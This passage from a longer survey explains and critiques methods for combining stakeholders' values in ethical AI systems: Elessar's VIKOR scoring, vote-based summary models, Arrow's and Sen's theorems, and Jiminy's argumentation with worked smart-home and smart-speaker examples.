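Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, accept that designers can't list all the relevant factors in advance. For example, how much an environmental monitoring drone may disturb wildlife can depend on the season, the place, local opinion and changing conservation priorities. They propose that designers fix the legal and safety limits and specify how the system should acquire and revise ethical preferences while it runs. This would let someone add the breeding season later without rebuilding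 the drone, but someone would still have to notice that it matters. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no tests.

Staab and colleagues also think that no predefined rule can cover every context, so their agents reason about each case afresh. They examined 200 steps where an agent leaked information despite the procedure. In 90% of them, the first error came during the initial risk assessment or planning, when the agent decides which information is sensitive and how much of it the task needs. The rest began in the later stages, which mostly check the plan for harmful inferences and broken norms.

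An agent that is unsure can ask its user. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on about a quarter of steps. GPT-5.4 asked on 89%, which would leave the user making most of the decisions. Asking also depends on the agent recognising that it may be missing information. If the care robot has no entry for cancelled prescriptions, the patient's refusal looks like any other, and the robot has no reason to ask him why.

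## Choosing by scores and votes

Once the robot has a score from each stakeholder for each option, it can calculate which option to choose, but the result depends on the rule it uses. In the care robot's table, adding the scores favoured telling the daughter, while maximin favoured another reminder. One well-known design blends these two rules, and another replaces them with a method closer to an election.

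### Elessar's three models

Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Elessar*, describe a framework for personal agents, such as an app that decides who may see its user's location. The example again involves Frank, who has promised to share his location with his mother, Grace. This time he is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. The agent keeps the three models described in the previous section, except that the stakeholder model is called a user model:

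- The world model records that Frank is in Times Square with Harold.
- The social model holds Frank's promise to Grace, which applies when he is away from home, and Harold's prohibition on sharing Harold's location publicly.
- The user model records that Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, and Harold about privacy.

The agent considers the norms and possible sanctions when it estimates how far each option promotes each value, and it may break a norm if doing so scores better. Users can weight their values by rating them on a fixed scale. The calculation leaves out Grace's values, even though she benefits from a norm.

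### The Times Square calculation

Elessar chooses with VIKOR, an engineering method for finding a compromise between conflicting criteria. It first turns every score into a loss. If an option scores *f* on a value with weight *w*, then

*loss = w × (best − f) / (best − worst)*

where "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest scores that any available option gets on that value. The best option therefore loses nothing and the worst loses the full weight. Frank's security, for example, has a weight of 1. It scores 0.5 if he shares with everyone, 1 if he shares with common friends and 0 if he shares only with Grace, so the losses are 0.5, 0 and 1.

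The agent then calculates three numbers for each option. *S* is the sum of all the losses, *R* is the largest single loss, and *Q* blends the two:

*Q = k × (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − k) × (R − lowest R) / (highest R − lowest R)*

The designer chooses *k*, which runs from 0 (only the largest loss matters) to 1 (only the sum matters). Ajmeri and colleagues use 0.5 here. The table leaves out four values on which the options don't differ.

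| Share with | Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | Frank's recognition (2) | Frank's security (1) | Harold's privacy (4) | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

Sharing only with Grace has the lowest *Q*. The agent picks the option with the lowest *Q* if its *Q* is lower than the runner-up's by at least a threshold, *h*, or if it also has the lowest *S* and *R*. Otherwise, the agent may pick any option whose *Q* is within *h* of the lowest. The threshold is supposed to reflect the user's attitude to risk. Here the gap is 0.33, so the agent shares only with Grace if *h* is smaller than that. VIKOR's customary threshold for three options is 0.5, which would let the agent share with everyone instead.

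The choice also depends on *k*. For any *k*, sharing with everyone has a *Q* of 1 − *k*, and sharing only with Grace has a *Q* of *k*/3. These are equal when *k* is 0.75. Above that, sharing with everyone has the lowest *Q*, so the agent would favour broadcasting Harold's location even though he explicitly prohibited it. The paper doesn't argue for 0.5 over 0.8, and it's hard to see what evidence could show which is right, because *k* expresses how much a large loss to one person should count against smaller losses to others.

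More strangely, deleting the middle option, sharing with common friends, turns the clear win into a tie. That option could not have won, since it had the highest *S* and tied for the highest *R*. But without it, the best available score for Frank's security drops from 1 to 0.5, so sharing with everyone no longer counts as a loss of security for him. Its *S* falls to 4, while the *S* for Grace stays at 5. The values of *R* are still 4 and 2, so the formula now gives both options a *Q* of 0.5.

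When there are only two options, and one has the lower *S* and the other the lower *R*, their *Q* values are always 1 − *k* and *k*, regardless of the size of the losses. At *k* = 0.5 the two options always tie, even if one would ruin Harold's week and the other would slightly bore Frank.

This gives some power to whoever lists the options. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) discusses rules from economics under which a group's preferences may depend on a reference set of relevant outcomes, and warns that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify almost any decision by handpicking that set. A designer could avoid this problem in Elessar by fixing the best and worst values in advance, for the scores and for *S* and *R*, so that they don't depend on which options are available.

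### Whose loss is the worst?

Ajmeri and colleagues describe *R* as the worst individual regret and connect it with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. But *R* is calculated as the largest loss on a single value, and a person has several values. Sharing only with Grace gives Frank a total loss of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is more than the 4 that Harold loses under either alternative. The agent treats Frank's loss as small because it is spread over three values. If it had first added up each person's losses and then minimized the largest total, it would have rejected the option it chose.

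The rescaling also affects how the options compare. In their simulation, the researchers measure a person's experience as the weighted sum of the original scores, without rescaling. By that measure, sharing with everyone gives Frank 5 and Harold 1.5, and sharing only with Grace gives Frank 0.5 and Harold 7.5. Sharing only with Grace therefore has the higher total (8 against 6.5) and the lower minimum (0.5 against 1.5). Both comparisons are the opposite of those based on *S* and *R*.

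The agent may still have made the right choice. Many people would say that Harold's explicit request should outweigh his nephew's wish to show off. But that argument is about what Harold is entitled to, and the formula produces the same answer for a different reason.

### The simulation

To test Elessar, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men, about their attitudes to privacy. The students also chose whom they would share their location with at places such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre, depending on who was with them. The team then simulated 580 agents, each with one student's attitudes and choices. The agents moved between eight places and decided what to share. The researchers compared Elessar with three simpler strategies: following only the primary user's preferences, choosing the most restrictive policy anyone wanted, and choosing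 the most common policy.

| Strategy | Mean experience | Worst individual experience | Best individual experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 3.071 |
| Primary user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 3.013 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 3.069 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 3.075 |

Elessar's advantage was large for the worst-off person and small on average. The pattern was similar in societies where most agents were cautious, middling or casual about privacy, except that the majority strategy had a slightly higher mean in the casual society (1.387 against 1.383). The most restrictive strategy did worst on average in every society, so sharing less is not always the safe choice. Its worst-off users also fared badly, presumably people who wanted others to know where they were.

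The test's main weakness is that the researchers preset the utilities. They gave each simulated person the highest utility for the policy that the student had chosen, and lower utilities for policies further from it. Elessar used these utilities to make its decisions, and the researchers used the same ones to score the results. The simulation therefore shows that the calculation works well if the utilities are right, but it gives no evidence that real users would be happier or that a real app could find out their utilities.

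The baselines are also easy to beat. A strategy that chose the highest total utility in each encounter would by definition have a mean at least as high as Elessar's, and a maximin strategy would do at least as well by the worst-off person. The paper tested neither, so it doesn't show how much Elessar's compromises lower the mean utility or the utility of the worst-off person. It treats the majority strategy as a form of utility maximisation, but Elessar's higher mean in the mixed society shows that the majority strategy doesn't maximise utility.

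### An election with 1.3 million voters

Elessar uses the preferences of only the people present, while the other approach collects those of a whole society in advance. According to Yu and colleagues, Greene and colleagues suggested in 2016 that agents could evaluate actions from different moral viewpoints and combine their verdicts by voting. They saw a difficulty in this because an ethical decision can have far more possible actions than voters, and many of the actions share features.

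Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, dealt with this by learning how voters value the features. They used the Moral Machine's data on self-driving cars, and their method has four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The data held 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people.
2. **Learn a model of each voter.** Each model has 23 weights for features such as the number of victims, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features plus some random variation. This works much like the Bradley-Terry model, but the variation follows a bell curve.
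3. **Summarise.** The program averages the 1.3 million sets of weights to make one summary model.
4. **Choose.** When the car faces a dilemma, it scores each available outcome with the summary model and takes the highest.

The third step is needed because a car with failed brakes has only a fraction of a second to decide. That is enough time to add up 23 numbers for each outcome, but not to consult more than a million models. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system only as a last resort, when the car has no technical way left to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

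### Swap-dominance

In the last step, the car only compares a few scores, but the random variation in the summary model connects this comparison to voting. Each time the program draws a random score for every outcome, it gets a ranking. Many draws would give it an imaginary electorate with many different rankings, and it could hold an election. This would normally be slow, because ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible rankings. The designer would also have to choose a voting rule, and different rules often produce different winners.

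Noothigattu and colleagues avoid both problems with a concept they call *swap-dominance*. Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Here is an invented example with 100 voters and three outcomes:

| Ranking | Voters | With A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 18 | B, C, A | 12 |
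| C, A, B | 11 | C, B, A | 9 |

The first number is higher in every row, so A swap-dominates B. A also swap-dominates C. Swap-dominance is a very demanding condition. The researchers prove that an outcome that swap-dominates every rival wins, or at least ties for first place, under every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because voters moved it up. Most familiar rules qualify, including plurality, which counts first choices, and the *Borda count*, which gives each outcome points for its place in every ranking.

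They also prove that, in the summary model, the outcome with the highest average score always swap-dominates the others. The car can therefore choose that outcome without running an election.

The same proof shows that the problem with deleted options can't arise in the summary model, at least under the Borda count and one other rule. The Borda count does have this problem in ordinary elections. Suppose half the voters rank five outcomes X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. With four points for first place and none for last, X beats Y by 6 to 5. If U and V become unavailable, Y beats X by 3 to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y. The summary model avoids this reversal because each outcome's average score depends only on its own features.

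### What the averaging hides

The theorem applies to the imaginary electorate, which always has a swap-dominating outcome because its voters are, in effect, one average person whose answers vary a little at random. Real voters who disagree in several directions may have no such outcome. The program settles their disagreement before the election by averaging their weights.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) shows that if people's preferences are weighted sums, choosing by their average weights is the same as choosing the option with the highest total welfare. The voting system therefore maximizes total welfare, and it requires people's weights to be on a common scale.

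That is a problem because the size of someone's weights partly reflects how consistent their answers were. Suppose the only difference between two outcomes is whether the car saves its passengers. Two voters have a weight of 1 in favour of the passengers, and a third has a weight of −3. The models predict that the first two would each save the passengers about 84% of the time, and that the third almost never would. If the three voted many times, the passengers would get about 56% of the votes. But the average weight is −0.33, so the car sacrifices the passengers. The third voter gets his way because his answers were more consistent, which doesn't necessarily mean that he cares more.

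The heart transplant paper reduces this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall length before averaging. In the example the weights become 1, 1 and −1, and the passengers survive. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues for treating the probability of a choice as a measure of benefit, but their own averaging seems open to a similar objection.

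In practice, the averaging seems to change few decisions. The researchers compared the summary model's choice with the winner of a Borda count based on rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes, and in 95.1% of those with ten. This is good evidence that the summary loses little, but both methods rely on the same models of the voters, so they can agree on the wrong answer if those models are wrong.

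The models are probably rough, since each voter answered only about 14 questions. In a separate test with 20 simulated voters and ten features, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models learned from 30 answers per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, which rose to 92.4% with 100 answers. They expect many errors to cancel out across a million people. Random errors should, but averaging wouldn't remove a mistake that many voters share, or the influence of a feature that shouldn't count, such as the victim's profession.

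Some of the same researchers later applied the approach to a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models of these voters predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. This looks like a better use of the method, since the voters knew the problem and were affected by the results.

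### Arrow's theorem

Averaging weights requires a common scale, and a vote on plain rankings would avoid that. But rankings have a problem of their own. Suppose waiting is no longer safe, and the care robot's three stakeholders rank the remaining options like this:

- Patient: remind again, tell the daughter, call the nurse
- Daughter: tell the daughter, call the nurse, remind again
- Care provider: call the nurse, remind again, tell the daughter

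The three voters prefer reminding to telling the daughter, telling the daughter to calling the nurse, and calling the nurse to reminding, each by two votes to one. Whatever the robot does, a majority would rather it did something else. If the robot holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, the order of the votes decides the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

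In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that one might expect of any procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking:

1. It works for any rankings that people might have.
2. It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties but never a cycle.
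3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No one person's preferences always prevail.
5. How the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Pairwise majority voting breaks the second condition. The Borda count breaks the fifth, because moving a third option up or down in a ranking can change the points the other two receive.

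A robot's maker therefore can't install one procedure that uses only rankings, suits every household and has all these properties. But a procedure can still work in some households. Majority voting works well when there are two options. It also works for any odd number of people whose preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be put in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it. The original scores in the care robot's table are single-peaked when the options are ordered from least to most intrusive: wait, remind, tell the daughter, call the nurse. The majority winner is then the middle person's favourite, which is telling the daughter.

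A designer can't count on this pattern. In the cycle above, the care provider would rather call the nurse or leave the matter with the patient than involve the patient's family, perhaps for reasons of confidentiality. That sensible preference is enough to break the pattern.

### The price of using scores

Arrow assumed that people supply only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Using scores instead avoids his impossibility result, but the economist Amartya Sen showed that this works only if the scores are comparable between people, which they are not if each person uses a private scale.

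The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that different rules need different comparisons between people. To add up scores, the robot must compare one person's gains and losses with another's. To use maximin, it only needs to compare people's levels of well-being, such as whether the patient would be worse off with one option than his daughter would be with another.

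In the care robot's table, adding 4 to each of the patient's scores doesn't change which option has the highest total, because every option gains the same amount. But the worst score for telling the daughter rises from 2 to 6, so maximin now favours telling her over a reminder. Squaring everyone's original scores keeps them in the same order, so maximin still picks the reminder. But calling the nurse now has the highest total, with 164 points against 153 for telling the daughter.

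Elessar relies on such comparisons, since it adds Frank's losses to Harold's. It therefore has the drawback of using scores, yet it still breaks a version of the fifth condition, because deleting one option changed how the other two compared.

Grading the options avoids Arrow's result while giving up less. People could grade each option as good, acceptable or terrible, and the robot could choose the option with the highest middle grade. With an odd number of people, this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are reworded for grades. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem doesn't cover grading. However, people have to use the grades in roughly the same way. If the robot applies this rule to the scores in its table, it calls the nurse, because that option has the highest middle score, 8, and the patient's score of 0 makes no difference.

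People can exaggerate their scores even on a common scale. The care provider most wants the robot to call the nurse. If the provider lowers its score for telling the daughter from 7 to 5, that option's total falls from 19 to 17, and calling the nurse wins with 18. Using rankings instead of scores doesn't prevent this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule for rankings always picks one winner, can pick any of three or more options and doesn't always choose one particular person's favorite, someone will sometimes gain by lying. A person may not know enough about the others to lie effectively, but software acting for that person might.

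*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the work of Noothigattu and colleagues to other kinds of dominance and finds that many well-known voting rules still choose the dominant option. It leaves open how to prevent people from lying or voting several times.

### Total, maximin and majority

With the original scores, summing and majority voting both favour telling the daughter, while maximin favours a reminder.

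Choosing the option with the highest total score takes account of everyone and of how much each person stands to gain or lose, but it can disadvantage the same person every time. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) gives an example with three agents and two options. The first option is worth 1 to each of two agents, and the second is worth 1 only to the third agent. A rule that maximises the total always picks the first option. The paper compares this with giving each agent control of a third of the probability, so that the third agent's option is chosen a third of the time. The expected total then falls from 2 to about 1.67. That loss seems reasonable for choices that recur, such as what music to play in a shared room. The method suits the care robot less well, since few people would want a lottery to decide what it does about a missed dose.

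Maximin protects a person who would fare badly under the option with the highest total. It is also hard to influence by adding allies. If an insurer with the same scores as the care provider were added, calling the nurse would then have the highest total, and telling the daughter would only tie with it in a majority vote. Maximin would still choose the reminder, because duplicating someone's scores doesn't change any option's lowest score.

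Maximin ignores everyone except the person with the lowest score. Suppose one option gives a hundred neighbours 10 points each and one person 4, and another gives all of them 5. Maximin picks the second, so the neighbours lose 500 points in total for one person to gain a single point. Rawls's own principle also concerned people's shares of basic goods, and the person with the lowest score for a particular decision may be very well off in general.

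Maximin doesn't necessarily lower the total in the long run. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) built it into agents that, unlike Elessar's, learn norms from experience. In two simulated harvesting scenarios, these agents learned norms that helped the worst-off, and their societies had higher overall welfare than societies of agents without maximin. This result is encouraging for settings where agents share resources repeatedly, but it is little evidence about a single choice between a father and his daughter.

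Majority voting needs the least information, and people already understand it. It also avoids comparing one person's feelings with another's, but this means two people with a mild preference can overrule one who is terrified. That is a serious fault when a decision mostly concerns one person's body, so majority voting is the hardest of the three rules to defend in the care example. It looks better when many people have similar stakes, as with the noise level in a library.

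The three rules also don't reserve any decision for one person. One could give the patient the final say over his own medicine, but Sen proved that even modest rights of this kind can conflict with unanimous preferences. In his example, Prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous novel, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man controls his own reading, Lewd's right ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and Prude's right ranks nobody reading it above Prude reading it. Yet both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the three outcomes are ranked in a cycle.

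The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads, and one response is to disregard such meddling preferences. That response is harder to apply to the care robot. The daughter's wish that her father take his pill is also a preference about someone else's life, but she may have to look after him if he doesn't.

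## Reaching agreement through arguments

Scores and votes leave out people's reasons. For example, a patient may refuse his evening pill because he believes he has already taken it. A care robot that could take his reason into account would check the pillbox and tell him if the evening dose is still there.

Liao and colleagues designed their smart home around Jiminy, a system named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. The stakeholders' stand-ins supply norms, and the machine builds arguments from those norms and its own observations, then works out which arguments can be accepted together. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which uses Jiminy-style advisers to supervise a learning agent, explains the advantage over majority voting. If stakeholders judge a case separately and then vote, one who knows something important can't tell the others, even though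 it might have changed their minds.

### Attack and defence

The method comes from a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. It represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments *attack* which. The rest follows from four definitions:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, the set contains something that attacks the attacker.
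- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.

In the pill example, the arguments "Leave him alone, because he has taken his pill" and "Remind him, because a dose is due" attack each other. "The dose is still in the pillbox" attacks the argument for leaving him alone, and no argument attacks it. The only preferred extension therefore contains the reminder and the observation about the pillbox, so the robot reminds him.

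### The smart home

The smart home has detected marijuana smoke in the teenager's room and has to decide whether to call the police. Each stakeholder's norms have the form "if this, then that", and the house chains them into arguments. For example, the law's norms are that if a minor smokes marijuana, the minor is behaving illegally, and that if someone behaves illegally, the police should be told. Together with the detected smoke, these norms form an argument for calling the police. Each norm is also labelled with the values it serves.

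| | Source | Argument | Values | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, the house should tell parents about bad behaviour, and once they know, it should not call the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy | B |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, so the house should call the police | Health, legality | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy | B |
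| D | Teenager | If the smoking is medical, it doesn't count as illegal | None | B |
| E | The house's observations | The smoking is recreational | None | D |

The arguments attack each other in three ways. A and B *rebut* each other because they reach opposite conclusions. D *undercuts* B because it concludes that one of B's norms does not apply. E *undermines* D by contradicting D's assumption that the smoking is medical.

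Nothing attacks E, so it belongs to every preferred extension. Since E attacks D and no argument can defend D, D belongs to none. B can't stand with A or C, but A and C can stand together, and each side attacks the other back. The house is left with two preferred extensions:

- {B, E}, which calls the police
- {A, C, E}, which does not

The manufacturer's norm makes an exception for reports that the law requires, so arguably C shouldn't attack B. Removing that attack leaves the same two extensions, because A still attacks B and so defends C.

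The house could have settled the dispute without ranking anyone's values if it had observed that the smoking was medical. E would then disappear, and nothing would attack D. D would defeat B, the only preferred extension would be {A, C, D}, and the house would not involve the police. Argumentation has an advantage here over a table of scores, which would need new scores for the medical case.

### Choosing between two extensions

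When the facts don't settle the dispute, the house compares the values behind each extension. Liao and colleagues assume this ranking, from highest to lowest: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health. The extension that supports calling the police has the values legality and health, and the other has all the values except legality.

They describe two ways to compare sets of values, which they take from earlier work on argumentation:

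- Under the *democratic* comparison, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains a value that ranks at least as high.
- Under the *elitist* comparison, one set is at least as good as another if the other set contains some value that ranks no higher than anything in the first.

The democratic comparison selects the police call because legality ranks above every value in the other extension. The elitist comparison keeps both extensions because both contain health, the lowest-ranked value.

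The names "democratic" and "elitist" are misleading. When the ranking is complete, as it is here, the democratic comparison depends only on the highest value in each set, and the elitist comparison only on the lowest. Neither depends on how many values or stakeholders are on each side, so it makes no difference that the parents and the manufacturer both oppose the call, or that their arguments serve five values and the law's serve two.

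Small changes to the ranking can change the outcome. If responsibility ranked above legality, the house would not call the police under the democratic comparison. If health came first, the two extensions would tie, because both sides invoke it. The labels also affect the outcome. If the law's norms were labelled only "legality", the house would call the police under the elitist comparison as well. A stakeholder who knew the ranking could therefore gain by choosing labels carefully.

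Liao and colleagues expect the authorities that certify such systems to supply the ranking, but say users could set it in less critical systems, which seem to include smart homes. The parents could then put responsibility first and win regardless of the law's norms, while the teenager probably wouldn't have access to the settings.

### Relating arguments, pooling norms and ranking stakeholders

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, rely less on a ranking. Their version first checks what each stakeholder's norms recommend separately. If a hospital's system detects ordinary smoke and everyone's norms favour sounding the alarm, it sounds the alarm. If the recommendations conflict, it goes through three steps and stops as soon as the conflict is gone:

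1. It relates the stakeholders' arguments to each other, to see which ones survive the others' attacks.
2. It pools the norms, so that one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders.
3. It applies rules about which stakeholder prevails in the given context.

Their main example is a smart speaker that overhears evidence of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders supply these norms:

| Stakeholder | Norms |
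|---|---|
| Law | The device must comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection law. |
| User | A device that collects data must protect its users' privacy. A device that finds a grave danger must report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds a grave danger must collect data without explicit permission. Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

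The manufacturer's norm about registration is *constitutive*, meaning it defines what counts as what, while the others are *regulative* and prescribe what to do. The model also allows *permissive* norms, which create exceptions, so an argument for a permission overrides an argument for a conflicting obligation.

The first step leaves two preferred extensions. Under one, the speaker should collect data without permission and report the danger, and under the other, it should protect privacy.

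Pooling the norms produces an argument that no stakeholder could have built alone. The manufacturer is registered in Norway, which counts as doing business there, so the law requires it to follow the GDPR. This makes the disagreement worse, because three extensions now stand:

- Comply with the law, follow the GDPR and report the danger.
- Collect data without permission and report the danger.
- Protect privacy and follow the GDPR.

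Pooling can also end a conflict. In a variant of the example, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with one that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. The manufacturer's registration triggers this permission, and only one extension remains, under which the speaker should comply with the law and report the danger.

In the original example, the speaker needs the third step. Its rules rank the law above the manufacturer when a device collects data. They also rank the law above the user when the device finds a grave danger, but below the user otherwise. The law's demand for compliance therefore defeats the user's demand for privacy. Only the privacy demand was attacking the user's other norm, about reporting, so that norm survives and takes effect. The speaker complies with the law, follows the GDPR and reports the danger.

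One safeguard prevents stakeholders from using a priority rule to establish their own priority. Suppose a rule gives the law priority in life-threatening situations, and the family disputes that the situation is life-threatening. The claim that it is life-threatening must be defensible before the rule gives the law any advantage.

Even after all three steps, several extensions may remain. The system could then let the device choose freely, or give it the obligations from a group of extensions that don't conflict. Liao and colleagues say the right choice depends on the device and the situation.

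The standard for accepting arguments also affects the advice. The *grounded extension*, the smallest admissible set that includes every argument it defends, is more cautious than the preferred extension. In the smart home example it is just {E}, so the house would accept that the smoking is recreational but would get no advice about the police. Liao and colleagues chose preferred extensions for the speaker partly because the grounded extension often gives no recommendation.

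### Who decides what conflicts

All the stakeholders in Jiminy share one list of which claims are incompatible. In the speaker example, this list treats complying with the law as incompatible with protecting privacy, even though the GDPR is a privacy law. The user might well reject that entry, but the model cannot represent this disagreement.

Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, studied what happens when people disagree about which arguments attack which. Suppose three people consider whether the care robot may tell the daughter about a missed dose, and one objection is that the patient wants privacy:

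- The first person thinks the objection matters, but that the danger to his health answers it.
- The second thinks it matters, but that the daughter's existing knowledge of his illness answers it.
- The third thinks it doesn't apply to close family.

All three conclude that the robot may tell her. But if the robot takes a majority vote on each attack, the objection passes two to one and each answer to it fails with only one vote, so the robot would reject a conclusion that all three accept.

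Chen and Endriss study rules for combining people's views about which arguments attack which. The rules decide each attack separately, treat all attacks alike and respect any unanimous view about an attack. Chen and Endriss prove that such a rule must copy one person's view of the attacks if it is always to preserve everyone's agreement that an argument is acceptable. Their proof uses a technique inspired by Arrow's work on rankings. The result doesn't apply directly to Jiminy, because its stakeholders share a list of conflicts, but someone has to write that list, so arguing about a decision doesn't remove the difficulty of combining people's views.

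### Agreement and fairness

Jiminy's answer is an agreement only in a limited sense. In the smart home example, the house calls the police even though the call still conflicts with the parents' norms. The house found two consistent positions and used a ranking to choose the law's position. If a different body had set the ranking, the same arguments could have led to the opposite outcome.

Much of the conflict is therefore left to whoever ranks the values or writes the rules about which stakeholder prevails. Liao and colleagues partly acknowledge this. In the 2019 paper they suggest that stakeholders may need another layer of argument to settle the ranking, and in the 2023 paper they assume that the rules of precedence are given. Another layer would help only if it ended in agreement, and people who disagree about whether to call the police may well disagree about how to rank legality and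 responsibility too.

The arguments are still useful, since they can settle some cases before any ranking applies, as in the medical version of the smoking case. People also accept many decisions made under rules they didn't choose. Liao and colleagues compare the stakeholders to countries in international law, where no country ranks above another. But each country has its own rules for cross-border cases, whereas Jiminy has a single set for everyone. Such a set could be legitimate if stakeholders had a say in writing it, but the design doesn't provide for that.

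The designers of Elessar, the location-sharing agent that balances total and individual losses, raise a different objection. They point out that a decision everyone agrees on, as Jiminy's is meant to be, may not be fair to everyone. The smart home example supports their point, because the calculation leaves out how much a police record would harm the teenager. Elessar would at least count that harm as a loss, if someone had assigned it a number.

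The order in which stakeholders take part could also be unfair. Liao and colleagues note that a user who has already seen the manufacturer's and the law's norms can write norms to defeat them. They suggest that social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, might help.

### Explaining a decision

Suppose the parents ask why the house called the police. Jiminy can give an explanation in three parts:

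1. **How it reached the conclusion.** It observed a child smoking marijuana. One norm classes this as illegal behaviour, and another says that the police should hear of illegal behaviour.
2. **Why it chose this position.** The extension containing this argument won the democratic comparison, in which legality ranks first.
3. **How it answered the objections.** It rejected A and C because B attacks them, and D because E attacks it.

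The explanation can also include the losing extension and why it lost. Liao and colleagues consider this important because people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another.

The answer to the teenager's objection is useful because it lets the family correct a mistake. If the smoking was medical, they can show the house a prescription. The answer to A and C is circular because A and B attack each other, so the same reasoning could have justified the opposite decision. The ranking decided the matter, so the parents also need to know who set it and how to challenge it.

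This kind of explanation is still more informative than a list of totals because it identifies the norms and facts that led to the decision. It is unknown whether ordinary users would understand it. The evidence for Jiminy consists of worked examples and proofs, and in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, Pardo, van der Torre and Yu describe only a plan for a platform to test such systems on users.

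### Situations nobody foresaw

Jiminy gives advice only when the facts match the conditions of at least one norm. Otherwise, the device follows its normal program. Liao and colleagues admit that stakeholders must therefore predict ethically sensitive situations. If no one has written a norm about a teenager who is unusually slow to wake up, the house will not treat this as an ethical matter, even if he has taken an overdose.

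They reply that people also sometimes realise only afterwards that they acted wrongly, and that legislators amend the law when new dangers appear. Stakeholders can likewise add norms later. This is reasonable for mistakes that can be corrected, but an amendment would come too late for the teenager.

If stakeholders can list the sensitive situations, they could perhaps settle each one before the device goes on sale. In a short summary of the 2023 work, Liao, Pardo and colleagues answer that stakeholders may change during the device's lifetime, and that Jiminy keeps a record of who supported which decision. Handling such changes and keeping a record are both useful, but a designer could also do this by storing the reasons with each settled case and updating the cases when a stakeholder changes. Reasoning on the spot seems more valuable when the facts can combine in too many ways for anyone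 to settle every case in advance.

### Norms that others can use

Stakeholders also take a risk when they write norms for Jiminy. In the speaker example, the manufacturer stated that registration in Norway counts as doing business there. Pooling the norms turned this statement into an argument against the manufacturer's own wish to collect data. Pardo and colleagues, who include two of Jiminy's designers, count it as a weakness that stakeholders can't control how the system uses their norms.

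*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* predicts that stakeholders will supply very little information. A manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works or what it has agreed with other companies. If stakeholders withhold norms, the system loses the shared knowledge that was supposed to make arguing better than voting. The thesis also objects that Jiminy needs many rules and a lot of computation.

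The University of Luxembourg's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, a project funded from 2025 to 2028, is developing a version called Dialogue Jiminy to give stakeholders more control. The stand-ins would try to persuade each other, and each would choose which norms to use and when. The manufacturer's stand-in, for example, could choose not to mention Norway. The outcome would depend partly on how well each stand-in argued, so a company that could afford a better one might have an advantage over a family. The work plan, in DJ4ME's *Organization*, also includes language models that turn people's informal norms into formal rules and write explanations in plain English, and case studies on autonomous cars and food recommendations.

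## Negotiating on people's behalf

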